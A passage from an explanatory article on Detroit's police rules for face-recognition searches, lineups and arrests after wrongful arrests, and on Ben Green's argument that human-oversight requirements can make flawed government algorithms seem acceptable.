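The report to the detective must describe the image's flaws and any edits, and disclose how many other photographs of the suspect are in the database. In the Williams case, that number could have led a detective to ask why the search had missed Williams's current licence photograph.

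The strictest limits apply after the search. Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence, independent of the face match, connects the suspect to the crime. The lineup may not contain an image from the search, and only someone who saw the offender in person may view the lineup. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time. Nobody may tell the witness that police used face recognition.

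Even if the witness picks the suspect, the police cannot make an arrest or request a warrant based on the match and the lineup alone. They also need independent evidence and written approval from two commanding officers. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that police and prosecutors must also tell defence lawyers when they have used face recognition as evidence.

These rules address the risk that a lineup can falsely confirm a look-alike. They do less to make the first comparison independent. The department told Michigan Public that its policy included "three independent sign offs", but the rules do not bar the second examiner from knowing the first one's conclusion. The ban on showing the witness an image from the search also has limited value, because a different photograph of the same look-alike could mislead the witness just as easily. Requiring independent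 evidence before the lineup gives much better protection.

Detroit's experience also suggests that a general warning is not enough to prevent wrongful arrests. Metro Times reports that police wrongly arrested two other Detroiters under an earlier policy that treated matches only as tips. One was Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking. According to FAS, surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

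It is unclear whether the new rules have prevented similar arrests. The agreement required an audit of searches since February 2017 in cases that led to an arrest or warrant. If the only support for the arrest or warrant was a match, alone or with a lineup, police had to notify the prosecutor. Police must also send a civilian board weekly counts of searches and leads, but they do not have to report how many leads proved wrong. Without that number, the board cannot tell how well the human check works.

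### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He argued that these policies can do harm because the promise of human review makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and lets agencies and developers avoid responsibility for its mistakes.

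An agency could follow the AI Act's two-person rule without showing that either person catches false matches. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that specialists do not think human oversight fully addresses the risks.

An imperfect check can still remove many errors. Even the untrained reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' study rejected most of the hardest false matches. Green's general finding is therefore not enough reason to abolish a check that has performed well on an agency's own false matches.

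But this reply applies only to the searches that an agency already makes. If the agency makes more searches because of the promise of human review, total errors can still rise. Those reviewers let 21% of the hardest false matches through, so the benefit disappears once the agency makes about 4.8 times as many searches (1 ÷ 0.21). Detroit's limit on the types of crime that qualify for a search helps prevent such an increase.

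Green's proposal would allow human checks. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would review both. For face recognition, that evidence should include the share of look-alikes that reviewers accept under realistic working conditions. Without this figure, an agency has no basis for telling the public that human review will catch the algorithm's mistakes.
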